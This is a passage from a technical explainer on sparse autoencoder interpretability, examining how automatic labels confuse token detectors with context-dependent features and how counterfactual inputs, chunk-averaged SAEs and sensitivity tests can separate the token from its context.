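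Spelling is hard for a related reason. An explainer also receives its text as tokens, and nothing in the token for "charity" shows that it begins with the same four letters as "charming", so the explainer must have learned that separately. The clearest example is in *Self-explaining SAE features*, where researchers asked Gemma 2B "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and replaced the activation at X with a latent's direction, so that the model explained its own latent. For a latent that fires on words starting with "Char", the answers included "a give or gift", presumably from "charity", and something beautiful or charming. Asking the model to repeat X instead of defining it sometimes recovered the letters.

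The same researchers graded 100 latents on which this method and Neuronpedia's labels disagreed. When a description of the word's meaning counted as correct, only the self-explanation was right in 33 cases and only the Neuronpedia label in 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. This is weak evidence about the usual pipeline, because an explainer that sees excerpts can at least compare "Charles" with "charity". Delimiters may help here too. Marking "coff" inside "coffin" forces the explainer's tokenizer to split the word there, which makes the fragment visible but may make the word harder to recognise.

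### Spurious localization

In the cases so far, the feature fires in a sensible place, but the highlight is a poor guide to it. In other cases, the place itself may mean little. Some properties, such as being in English or being about contract law, apply to a whole passage. According to the spurious localization hypothesis, an SAE's training makes the latent for such a property fire at scattered positions, and the explainer then searches those positions for a meaning they don't have.

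The argument rests on the cost of firing. An SAE handles each token separately, and in the classic version training adds a penalty λ for every unit of activation. Let *a* be the strength with which the property is present at one token, and suppose no other latent overlaps with it. The best activation *f* minimises

(*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*,

which gives *f* = max(0, *a* − λ/2). If λ/2 is 1 and the property has strengths 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.3 on four successive tokens, the latent fires on the second and fourth and is silent on the others. The property never went away. Newer SAEs often cap the average number of active latents instead, at 20 per token for example, and then the property has to compete with whatever else is going on at each token. *Priors in Time* (2025) makes a related theoretical argument: if concepts pile up as a text goes on while the allowance stays fixed, an SAE can fail to capture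 the structure that builds up over time.

An explainer given the scattered highlights could mislabel the feature by naming the words that happened to cross the threshold, or by naming the subject of the passage without accounting for the gaps.

This remains a hypothesis, and the closest thing to a test supports only its first half. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and measured how far the model's activations stay aligned with a latent's direction after it fires. The alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in a control made of sentences from unrelated documents, so the continuity of the document sustains the signal. But the measurement includes later tokens on which the latent fires again, and these could account for some of the persistence. A second experiment gives stronger evidence.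 Adding a latent's earlier firings to the reconstruction of later tokens reduced the SAE's remaining error, mostly by adding more of the same direction, so the signal was still present and the SAE had captured too little of it.

Luo and colleagues also built an SAE in which each latent learns how long to carry its activation forward. The slowest 1% of latents, which carry it longest, fired on broad subjects. Slower latents generally favoured punctuation and conjunctions, whereas faster ones favoured nouns. On Gemma, labels for the slowest 1% scored 0.79, against 0.89 for the fastest half. The lower score is consistent with highlighted commas misleading the explainer, but also with broad subjects being harder to predict token by token.

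Bhalla and colleagues trained an SAE with an objective that encourages a fifth of its latents to behave alike on adjacent tokens. These latents fired more smoothly, and the SAE captured more about the subject of a text, but its labels scored no better than those of two ordinary SAEs. All three scored 0.83 on Gemma, and the new SAE scored slightly worse on Pythia. This suggests that scattered firing isn't the main cause of bad labels, but the scores are averages over every kind of latent, so labels for the contextual ones could still have improved.

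In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) observed that conceptual features commonly fire at scattered positions, so they trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. In one test case, a chatbot wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The labels of the ordinary SAE's most active latents mentioned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE had a latent for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind. The researchers also tried two ways of ranking the ordinary SAE's latents. Against the one that did better, a judge model found the averaged SAE's labels to be the fuller description about 80% of the time across 2,000 turns.

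The comparison changes two things at once, though, because the averaged SAE learns different latents and its explainer sees whole turns with no tokens highlighted. A third SAE in the study, which Der and colleagues trained on both averages and single tokens, helps separate the two. They labelled its latents in the ordinary way, from highlighted tokens. It too had a latent for wrong answers to such puzzles, and the explainer described that latent correctly. In that case at least, highlights on individual tokens did not stop the explainer from naming a property of the whole answer. The ordinary SAE may have had no latent for wrong answers to these puzzles.

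## How many features really are token detectors?

The number of labels that wrongly describe a feature as just a token detector depends partly on how many features really are token detectors. Published estimates of the share of token detectors vary widely, from about 0.1% to nearly 50% for one widely used set of SAEs.

### Measuring how narrowly a feature fires

Run a corpus through the model and add up a feature's activation separately for each token in the vocabulary. Let *p*(*t*) be token *t*'s share of the total. Token concentration is the largest of these shares, or the sum of the few largest. Token distribution entropy uses all of them:

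H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and log₂ *n* if it falls evenly on *n* tokens.

Suppose one feature has 92% of its activation on "bank", 5% on "Bank" and 3% on "banks". Its concentration is 0.92 and its entropy is

0.92 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.03 × 5.06 ≈ 0.48 bits.

A second feature has 20% of its activation on "bank" and 10% on each of eight other financial words. Its concentration is 0.20 and its entropy is

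0.2 × 2.32 + 8 × 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 3.12 bits,

about what nine equally common tokens would give.

The entropy values don't show that the first feature is a token detector or that the second depends on context. A feature that fires on "the" only in mathematical text depends on context but has an entropy of zero, whereas a feature that fires on every digit has a high entropy and needs no context.

| Invented feature | Concentration | Entropy (bits) | Does the earlier text matter? |
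|---|---|---|---|
| Every "bank", and weakly on "Bank" and "banks" | 0.92 | 0.48 | No |
| "the", only in mathematical text | 1.00 | 0 | Yes |
| Every digit from 0 to 9, equally | 0.10 | 3.32 | No |
| Nine financial words, only in text about finance | 0.20 | 3.12 | Yes |

Both measures use only the places where the feature fires, so they leave out every "the" on which it doesn't. The lookup table of average activations that Bills and colleagues used as a baseline includes those cases. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a corpus, 2% of its uses are in mathematical text, and the feature fires with strength 1 on each of those and nowhere else. The table predicts 0.02 for every "the" and zero for every other token. These predictions have a variance of about 0.000019, compared with 0.000999 for the real activations, so the table explains about 2% of the variation. It would explain all of the variation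 for a feature that fires equally on every "the" and on no other token, although the entropy is zero for both features.

### "The" in mathematics

The mathematical "the" has a real counterpart in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which describes SAEs of several sizes trained on a one-layer language model. One of the 512 latents in the smallest SAE fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "remainder". It also fires on a few other words that come before a noun phrase, such as "this" and "special", so its entropy is presumably low but not zero.

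Bricken and colleagues use the term "token-in-context features" for features that respond to a particular token in a particular context, and were surprised by how many they found. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, one "the" latent promotes "dataset" and "classifier", another "quotient" and "subgroup", and a third "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". An explainer that described only the token would give all of these latents the same label.

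*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a latent that fires on some apostrophes and no other tokens. Two other latents fire on the apostrophes in contractions such as "I'll" and "don't". Removing the first latent lowers the model's prediction of "s" more than that of any other token, so it probably fires on apostrophes that are likely to be followed by "s".

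These latents could be an artefact of how SAEs learn. An SAE can represent "the" in a physics text with two active latents, one for the word and one for the subject, or with a single latent for the combination. Training penalises activity, which favours the single latent even if the model itself represents the word and the subject separately. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the model probably does represent the combination to some extent. With only separate representations, the model could only add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words common in physics. A separate direction for the combination allows a sharper prediction. The question matters little for labelling, because the latent fires on only some uses of "the" either way, and a good label would specify which.

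The number of token detectors also depends on dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues' small dictionaries contain many latents that seem to fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" that begins a word. They found these odd, because the model could learn what tends to follow "P" without using any of the layer's capacity. Their larger dictionaries instead have many "P" latents, each for different contexts. So a latent in a small dictionary can be a true token detector, and be correctly labelled as one, while covering many context-dependent features that the SAE was too small to separate.

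### Two counts of the same dictionaries

The largest count so far covers 3.9 million latents from six models. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, took each latent's twenty strongest activations and applied three rules:

- One token, ignoring capitals, must fill at least 60% of the twenty places.
- The second-strongest activation must be at least 30% weaker than the strongest.
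- The token must begin with a space or its equivalent, which is meant to exclude fragments of words.

In GPT-2 Small, 364 latents passed, which is 0.12% of the 294,912 latents across all twelve layers. The published figure is 1.48% because it was calculated by dividing the twelve-layer total by the number of latents in one layer.

The result depends heavily on the rules. Without the third rule, 4,227 latents pass. Loosening the thresholds as well raises that to 7,171, or 2.4% of the total. More than nine in ten of the latents that meet the first two rules fail only because their token doesn't count as a complete word. A latent for the fragment "coff" or for full stops would fail, although a token-identity label could be exactly right for either.

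About 91% of the 364 latents that pass are in layer 0. In these SAEs, layer 0 is the activation before the model's first attention step, so it holds only the token and its position. No latent there can depend on earlier text, yet only 1.35% of the layer's latents pass. Many of the others presumably fire on groups of tokens or on fragments. The second rule probably excludes some too, since a latent that fires equally strongly on every "bank" has no gap between its two strongest activations. The test seems to pick out a narrow kind of token detector and miss most features that need no context.

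*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) gives a very different estimate for the same GPT-2 dictionaries. It estimates that 35% to 45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common word pairs. Dooms and Wilhelm fed the model bare tokens, each preceded only by the start-of-text marker, and recorded which latents fired. In layer 8, 76% of latents fired on at least one bare token. For 39% of those, or about 30% of all latents, the bare token that activated the latent most strongly matched the latent's top token.

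They also went through the first 21 latents of that layer by hand and described nine as single tokens, including "in", "told", "With" and "Pier", and four more as collections of tokens, such as "weeks/months/years". Nine of 21 is 43%, but with such a small sample the true share could easily be from 24% to 63%. Cho and colleagues' strict rules leave only about 33 single-token latents in all eleven layers after the first.

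For judging labels, 0.12% is surely too low, and 35% to 45% may well be too high. The bare-token test shows that a latent can fire without context, but not that it fires in every context. For example, a latent that fires on "bank" alone and after talk of money, but not after talk of rivers, would count as a token feature. If the hand count rests only on activating excerpts, it has the same weakness as an explainer's label. Testing each latent on its token in many different contexts would settle the matter, but neither count includes such a test.

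Cho and colleagues also checked the labels on Neuronpedia. The label contained the top token for 64% of the latents that passed their rules and for 8% of the rest. Very few latents pass, so most labels that contain the top token belong to latents that fail. If these rates hold in every layer of GPT-2 Small, about 23,600 latents that fail have such a label, compared with about 230 that pass. Many of the 23,600 labels may be fine, either because they add a condition on the context or because the latent doesn't need one. But a researcher who sees a token named in a label can't assume that the latent would pass the strict test.

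The count also varies with the SAE. By these rules, the share of single-token latents is 46 times as high in the public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B as in those for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the gap may come from the measurement, because a conversion step altered the activations of the Llama SAEs. When Cho and colleagues instead compared latents' directions with the model's token embeddings, they found 2,872 single-token latents in the Llama SAEs. This method selects the most extreme latents in each layer, so it can find examples but can't measure how common they are.

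### Why training favours common tokens

An SAE has to reconstruct activations at every position in a corpus, and Dooms and Wilhelm argue that common words and word pairs dominate this task. One reason is that a prompt's activation, even deep in a model, still resembles the activation of the prompt's last token alone. They compared the two across 38,000 prompts and found a high similarity in every model and layer they tried. Even in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the single token with the most similar activation was the prompt's last token, or a near-identical one, more than 20% of the time.

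The other part is frequency. In a large web corpus, some short sequences occur over a million times as often as others. Training minimises the average squared error, so a latent that removes an error of size *g* on a fraction *q* of positions lowers the average by *qg*. If a token makes up 1% of the text and its component of the activation has a squared length of 4, a latent for it lowers the average error by 0.04. A latent for a topic that covers 0.5% of positions, with a component of squared length 1, lowers it by 0.005. The token latent reduces the error eight times as much, even if the topic has more effect on what the model writes next.

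The evidence fits this account. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, reconstruction error falls as a token becomes more common, and fewer latents fire for it, as we would expect if the SAE had set aside latents for common tokens. Bricken and colleagues found single-token latents even in a model with shuffled weights. But deeper layers depend less on the last token. According to a longer post on *Tokenized SAEs*, about 24% of latents in layer 8 respond to no common short sequence. The post also acknowledges that the last few tokens approximate the activation well only in squared error. When that approximation replaces the activation, the model predicts the next word noticeably worse, so the small part that context contributes matters a good deal.

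To free latents for that part, Dooms and Wilhelm add a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The reconstruction becomes

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_lookup(t),

where *t* is the current token. Each vector starts out as a scaled copy of the activation that its token produces alone. The table supplies the predictable part of the activation, so the SAE gains little from a latent that only reconstructs a token. On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, these tokenized SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. The share of latents that fired on any bare token was below 5%.

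It is less certain whether the new latents are more meaningful. Dooms and Wilhelm scored the complexity of 20 latents from each of five SAEs, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. However, the older public SAE for the same layer scored 2.5 without one, so the ordinary SAEs they trained for comparison may have been unusually simple. Among the first 25 latents they list from a tokenized SAE, one has a broad theme, movie storylines. Most of the others they could describe depend on a few nearby tokens, such as "shown that" and "found that", or a number followed by "feet" or "degrees". This suggests that the table mostly replaces latents for single words with latents for short phrases. It also left more latents that never fire, between 10%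 and 50% depending on the layer.

A tokenized SAE uses the same encoder as an ordinary SAE, and the encoder still receives the whole activation. A latent can therefore fire on a single token, and an explanation generated from its excerpts may still do no more than name that token.

### Rewarding features that last

A topic usually lasts for many tokens and a word for one or two, so another way to get fewer token features is to reward latents for staying active. The SAE of Bhalla and colleagues does this for a fifth of its latents. Let z_t be the activations of those latents at one token, z_{t−1} their activations at the token before, and s the cosine similarity between two such lists. For each pair of neighbours, training adds a loss of the form

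−log [ exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}) / Σ_j exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}^(j)) ],

where *j* runs over all the pairs in the training batch. The loss is small when the two neighbours have similar activations and tokens from other passages have different ones. Without the comparison to other passages, the latents could satisfy it by never changing. A latent that fires only on "bank" differs between one token and the next, which raises the loss, so training discourages it in this group. The remaining 80% of latents face no such pressure and can still represent single words.

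The method mainly sorts features rather than removing any one kind, and it involves a trade-off. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, classifiers trained on the latents improved by 0.11 at identifying which passage a token came from but worsened by 0.10 at identifying its part of speech. Replacing the comparison with a simple penalty on change made the classifiers worse at identifying both the passage and its subject.

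Fixing the size of the group in advance leaves open how many features would last if training could decide. In the SAE of Luo and colleagues, each latent *j* has a stored value *h* that combines its past with its new activation *a*:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t).

Training sets λ separately for every latent. With λ at 0.5, the stored value halves at each token unless the latent fires again, and with λ at 0.99 it takes about 69 tokens to halve. Most latents ended up with short memories and a few with long ones, and this held for different starting points, sequence lengths and model sizes. Among the examples Luo and colleagues inspected, the latents with short memories often responded to letters, parts of words or grammatical patterns. The latents with the longest memories were almost as good for predicting the current subject of a text as latents chosen using subject labels.

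This suggests that most of what an SAE learns is local, even when it could carry information forward with little penalty. But local features need not be token detectors. The invented latent for "bank" after talk of money fires on one token at a time, so it would count as fast, but it depends on text that may be many sentences back.

### Averaging over whole passages

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages, which they call chunks. They took the activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. One SAE, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs a chunk's average activation. A second, Cross-Chunk, uses one chunk's average to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the model has processed separately. A third combines the two tasks. For comparison, they trained two SAEs on single tokens, one standard and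 one using Bhalla and colleagues' method. All five SAEs had 65,536 latents and were trained on the same billion tokens of text.

Averaging makes single words much less important to the training objective. In a chunk of 128 tokens, it shrinks a component that appears at only one token to 1/128 of its size and cuts that component's contribution to the squared error to about 1/16,000, while a component present at every token keeps its full size. Words and formatting that recur throughout a passage also remain in the average, so Mean-Chunk can still learn surface features. Cross-Chunk training favours them less, because a passage's exact wording does little to predict the wording of a neighbouring passage.

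To find out how many latents capture a high-level concept, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 at random from each SAE. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, received ten passages on which the latent was strongly active, each from a different document, without the name of the SAE or the activation strengths. It had to choose among three verdicts:

- No reusable rule covers at least six passages.
- A single surface rule, such as an exact token, a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, explains at least eight.
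- A coherent meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six.

A latent passed only if it received the third verdict and no surface rule was enough to explain its pattern. In the standard SAE, 17.2% of latents passed, compared with 34.8% in Mean-Chunk. With 1,000 latents from each, sampling error is only two or three percentage points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. The SAE that rewards persistence did no better than the standard one, at 16.8%.

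Not all of the remaining 82.8% of the standard SAE's latents are token detectors. Those with the first verdict have no clear pattern, and there could be many of them, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest that noisy latents are very common. The second verdict covers names, code and local grammar as well as single tokens.

The test may also misclassify context-dependent features, because the judge, like most explainers, is given only passages where the latent is active. The judge would probably fail the invented "bank" latent, since a surface rule would explain all ten passages. This affects the standard SAE more, because a latent that responds to the average of a whole chunk is less likely to have the same word in all its passages. The doubling is probably real, but the 17.2% may be too low. Both figures also depend on how a single judge model distinguishes surface patterns from concepts.

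A second experiment relies less on that distinction. It tested whether latents for five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, still respond when the usual words are missing. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote 500 passages for each kind. Wang and colleagues used 400 of them to choose one latent per SAE and set its threshold so that at most 5% of unrelated documents would exceed it. DeepSeek then rewrote each of the other 100 in two ways, one removing cue words such as "wait" but keeping the reasoning, and the other removing the reasoning but keeping cue words.

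Without the cue words, the Mean-Chunk latent for backtracking still detected 66% of the passages. The latents from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%, about the rate the threshold allows for unrelated text. On the original passages, the persistence-rewarding SAE had the highest average recall across the five kinds of reasoning. Its backtracking latent evidently responded to the words that usually accompany backtracking.

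The comparison is less fair as a ranking of SAEs. The first rewrite was designed to remove the words on which the token-level latents had fired, and the second to keep them, but Mean-Chunk faced no equivalent test of its own weak points. The comparison also used only one latent from each SAE per kind of reasoning, and other latents in a standard SAE, alone or combined, might have done better. The results also depended on the scoring method. When Wang and colleagues averaged the standard SAE's activations over chunks of 128 tokens and reset the threshold, its recall on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, but the share of cue-word-only passages it correctly rejected rose by 24 points.

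The retrieval results do not depend on a judge or on rewritten passages. Given one chunk, the task was to find, among 749 candidates, another from the same document that shared hardly any words with it. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the better token-level SAE. Chunk-level SAEs are a poor substitute in work that depends on knowing which token a feature responds to, such as circuit analysis, because they produce only one set of activations per passage.

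## How can counterfactual inputs separate the token from its context?

We can directly test whether a latent would still fire on the same token in a different passage by writing that passage. A counterfactual input is a text edited to change one thing while the rest stays fixed.

### The two-by-two test

A complete test needs four versions of a sentence, with the token present or absent and the context present or absent. For "bank" and talk of money, they could be:

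| | Money comes up first | Money does not come up |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" | With her wages in her purse, she walked to the bank. | With her paddle in her hand, she walked to the bank. |
| Another word | With her wages in her purse, she walked to the shop. | With her paddle in her hand, she walked to the shop. |

Write the four activations as a11, a10, a01 and a00, where the first index marks the token and the second the context. So a10 is the activation for "bank" without money, and a01 is the activation for money without "bank". The interaction is

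a11 − a10 − a01 + a00.

This is the part of the response to the full combination that remains after subtracting the separate effects of the token and the context. Three invented features show how to read it:

| Invented feature | a11 | a10 | a01 | a00 | Interaction | Label it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-only | 8 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | "the word 'bank'" |
| Context-only | 8 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 0 | 0.1 | "talk of money" |
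| Token-in-context | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 6.5 | "the word 'bank' after talk of money" |

All three features have the same a11, so sentences that mention both money and "bank" can't be used to distinguish them. A low interaction supports a token-identity label only when a10 is also high, since the context-only feature has the lowest interaction of the three. The interaction can also be negative. A feature that fires at 8 when the word, the subject, or both are present has an interaction of 8 − 8 − 8 + 0 = −8, and its label needs an "or".

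A high interaction describes when the latent fires but doesn't show how the network produces that pattern. Suppose an encoder adds 5 for the token and 5 for the context, subtracts 6, and sets negative results to zero. The activation is 4 when both are present and 0 in the other three cases, so the interaction is 4, even though the encoder only added two separate signals. This makes no difference for labelling, but it would matter to someone arguing that the model has its own representation of the combination.

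Activations vary from sentence to sentence, so each cell needs several sentences. If the standard deviation is 3 and each cell has ten sentences, the interaction has a standard error of √(4 × 3² / 10) ≈ 1.9. An interaction of 6.5 would clearly exceed the noise, but one of 3 could be chance. When "bank" is missing, measuring only at the replacement word could miss a context-only latent, which might fire on "wages" instead. Taking the highest activation anywhere in the sentence, in all four versions, avoids that problem.

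*From Input to Output* (2026) describes a latent that comes close to a pure interaction. A language-model agent ran 255,994 tokens through the subject model one at a time, and the latent fired on none of them. When "Despite" came before each token, the latent fired on 39 of them, at strengths of up to 9.75. For the strongest, a11 is 9.75 and a10 is zero. a01 is also almost always zero, because nearly every other token after "Despite" failed to activate the latent. However, adding "Despite" also moved each token from first position to second, so a scan with a different opening word is needed to show that "Despite" itself makes the difference.

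### One word in two senses

Ambiguous words are a convenient source of test sentences because the token stays the same while the context changes its meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as with an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth. In the other half, the meanings differ, as with outer "space" and the "space" between teeth. The test checks whether the same latent is the most active one on the word in both sentences, which ideally happens when the meanings match and not when they differ.

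The results for three public SAEs, recalculated as the share of pairs with the same top latent, were:

| Subject model | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

In the Pythia and Gemma SAEs, the word's meaning made almost no difference to which latent was strongest. With 556 pairs of each kind, a gap of four points could be chance. Both columns are necessary because an SAE whose latents fired at random would almost never repeat a latent, so it would look perfect if we had only the different-meanings column. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Minegishi and colleagues trained, different meanings were more likely to have different top latents from about the sixth layer on.

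For many words, then, a token-identity label may fairly describe the strongest latent, at least across the two senses tested. But the test covers only that latent, and another latent active on the word may carry the sense. Minegishi and colleagues also acknowledge that the strongest latent sometimes reflects something other than the word's meaning, and they tested latents without looking at labels.

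*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examines all the active latents in SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, using 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word. Depending on the layer, 18% to 36% of these latents were sense-blind, meaning that they fired for both senses of a word and their average activations for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. Quadrupling the size of the GPT-2 dictionary didn't reduce this share.

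Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that such latents represent word forms, but their test of latents can't establish this because it compares a11 with a10 and leaves out the cells with a different word. One of their example latents, from GPT-2, responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", but it also fires on 47.5% of all inputs. It fails to distinguish word senses because it is unselective in general. Its Neuronpedia label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is surely wrong, but "the word 'church'" would be no better.

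Word order may also inflate the figure. If the clue to a word's sense comes after the word, no latent could have used it, so some of the latents counted as sense-blind may have lacked the information needed to tell the senses apart.

Ait Hou and Hwa also ran a two-by-two comparison of whole sets of neurons, crossing same or different word with same or different meaning. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made the neurons' activations more alike than sharing a meaning did. The interaction between word and meaning was below 0.04 in every model. Because it is calculated from the similarity of thousands of neurons at once, it could be this small even if a few neurons had large interactions, so it doesn't show that token-in-context features are rare. In most of the models, fewer than 1% of neurons distinguished the senses strongly.

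How an SAE was trained can also affect whether a token-identity label is right. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a latent for Gemma 2 9B that covers both baked cookies and browser cookies. In an SAE trained with an extra penalty, one latent responds to the food and two others respond to web tracking. The label "the word 'cookies'" is reasonable for the mixed latent but bad for the other three.

### Keeping the meaning and dropping the word

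The opposite edit keeps the context and removes the token, for example by rewording the sentence. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Neuronpedia labels for Gemma 3 27B on 300 English sentences, their paraphrases, and their Russian and Serbian versions. Karne recorded which latents fired on the last token of each sentence, then kept those that had a label about content and fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. When the English sentence was reworded, these latents failed to fire 14.8% of the time in layer 16 and 7.3% in layer 53. On unrelated English sentences, they failed to fire 78% and 95% of the time.

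Most of these sentences presumably end with a full stop. If so, the comparison held the last token fixed and changed only what came before it. On that assumption, the latents in layer 53 fired on about 93% of full stops after the same content and 5% of those after different content, so "full stop" would be a very poor label for them. These figures cover only latents that had already passed a test of responding to content, so they don't measure how common such latents are.

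The paraphrases also leave some tokens in place. The model that wrote them was told to keep names, numbers and technical terms unchanged, so a latent that depends on a name earlier in the sentence would pass. Spelling still affects even these latents. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters, and converting between them changes only the script. In layer 53, the latents missed 25.6% of the Latin versions and 34.6% of the Cyrillic ones.

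A miss doesn't always mean the label was too broad. Karne inspected 60 cases in which a latent failed on a Serbian sentence. In 42% of them, the sentence didn't contain the concept in the label, so the latent must have fired on the English and Russian versions for some other reason.

### Writing new texts from the label

Researchers can also use a label to generate test sentences, as Jing Huang and colleagues did in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, their 2023 audit of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 labels at random from those that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 matching words or phrases and put each one in a sentence. The team also searched a corpus for text that activated the labeled neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text matched the label.

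Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so the neurons failed to fire on over a third of the texts that matched their labels, and half of the texts on which they fired did not match. The original scores did not predict which of these 300 labels would do well, as their correlation with the audit's combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1.

Huang and colleagues give a simple argument for how a bad label can score so highly. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. The original scoring used ten excerpts, the five strongest and five at random. The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the random five. If a share *p* of excerpts contains it, the probability is

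1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*,

or about 0.5% if one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001". The same argument covers token-identity labels. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "bank", and three in ten of those are not about money, five random excerpts will include a non-financial "bank" about 0.15% of the time. Writing sentences from the label gets around this rarity, because "2001" then appears in about half of them.

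It works less well for "bank". The label "the word 'bank'" doesn't specify different senses, so a language model asked for sentences with the word may put most of them in a financial setting, where the latent fires and the label looks correct. That model needs an explicit instruction to use the word in unrelated contexts. A sentence that contains the token but doesn't activate the latent can then also serve as a hard negative in scoring.

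This may partly explain why labels about form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78 in the audit, compared with 0.62 for other labels. Labels about form may also simply be right more often.

One neuron in the audit was labeled "days of the week", but the label left out the effect of the preceding word. The neuron failed to fire on days that did not follow "on", such as "Thursday" at the start of a sentence, and it consistently fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they did follow "on". A preceding "on" can't be the full condition either, since the neuron also fired on "every Wednesday".

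Another neuron had a label about small or minor changes. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron responded much the same to both, which showed that the label was too narrow.

The audit covers neurons in an old model and labels from an old explainer, so its percentages are weak evidence about current labels for SAE latents. Its method is less dated. For example, the clarity score of Puri and colleagues also relies on texts written from labels.

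When such a text fails, the label may be at fault, or the latent may fire on some texts about a subject and not on others, for no reason that a label could express. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these two explanations by leaving out the label. They showed GPT-4.1-mini fifteen excerpts on which a latent fired and asked for new texts like them. They then measured the share of new texts on which the latent fired, which they call its sensitivity.

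In a large Gemma 2 2B SAE, 82 of 1,347 latents with standard label scores of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. The quality of the new texts doesn't seem to explain this. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed and 83% of real excerpts as indistinguishable from the real excerpts. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with about a million.

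If texts based on the excerpts activate a latent and texts based on its label don't, the label is probably missing a condition. Tian and colleagues made a similar comparison in early trials and found that adding automatic labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. They attributed this to the labels being too general and imprecise. They give no figures, but we would expect this result if many labels left out context.

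Their main results probably understate the role of context. They cut each excerpt to ten tokens on either side of the firing token and kept only latents that still fired on at least 90% of the shortened excerpts. A latent that needs a mention of money thirty tokens earlier would fail this check. In the largest SAEs, 79% of the latents failed. Shortening an excerpt is a crude counterfactual that removes distant text but keeps the token and its neighbours, so the high failure rate suggests that distant text often matters. However, two failures in fifteen excerpts were enough to exclude a latent, and some of those failures may have come from weak firings that any edit would have stopped.

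### Edits that change more than one thing

Replacing "bank" with "shop" changes one word, but replacing the talk of money changes most of the sentence, so a drop in activation after the second edit is harder to interpret. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding context or wrapping a prompt in a new format changed the set of active latents more than altering punctuation or substituting words. Some of that change is unrelated to the condition being tested. Using several varied contexts about money, and several that are not, makes it less likely that an accidental difference explains the result.

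*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports a mismatch between how much an edit changes the meaning for people and how much it changes the set of active latents. Readers therefore can't reliably judge an edit's effect on the latents by how large the edit looks.

This problem is worse with pairs of existing sentences. "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether" and "The space between his teeth" differ in length, grammar and nearly every word, so a difference in their top latents may not be due to the sense of "space". Editing a sentence gives more control but can make it unnatural, and a latent may then respond to that instead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) inserts a feature's top tokens into non-reasoning text, which carries this risk. Even the set of ambiguous words contains an ungrammatical sentence, "She save the old family photographs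 in a drawer".

Human checks help catch bad inputs. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases in Karne's study without changes but only 71% of the Serbian ones, and they corrected the rest. Huang and colleagues judged over 95% of their generated sentences valid. They also told GPT-3.5 not to start sentences with the test word, which leaves room for context before it. Tian and colleagues gave no such instruction. In about 30% of their generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word meant to make the latent fire, and those texts failed more often.

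### When does a feature count as firing?

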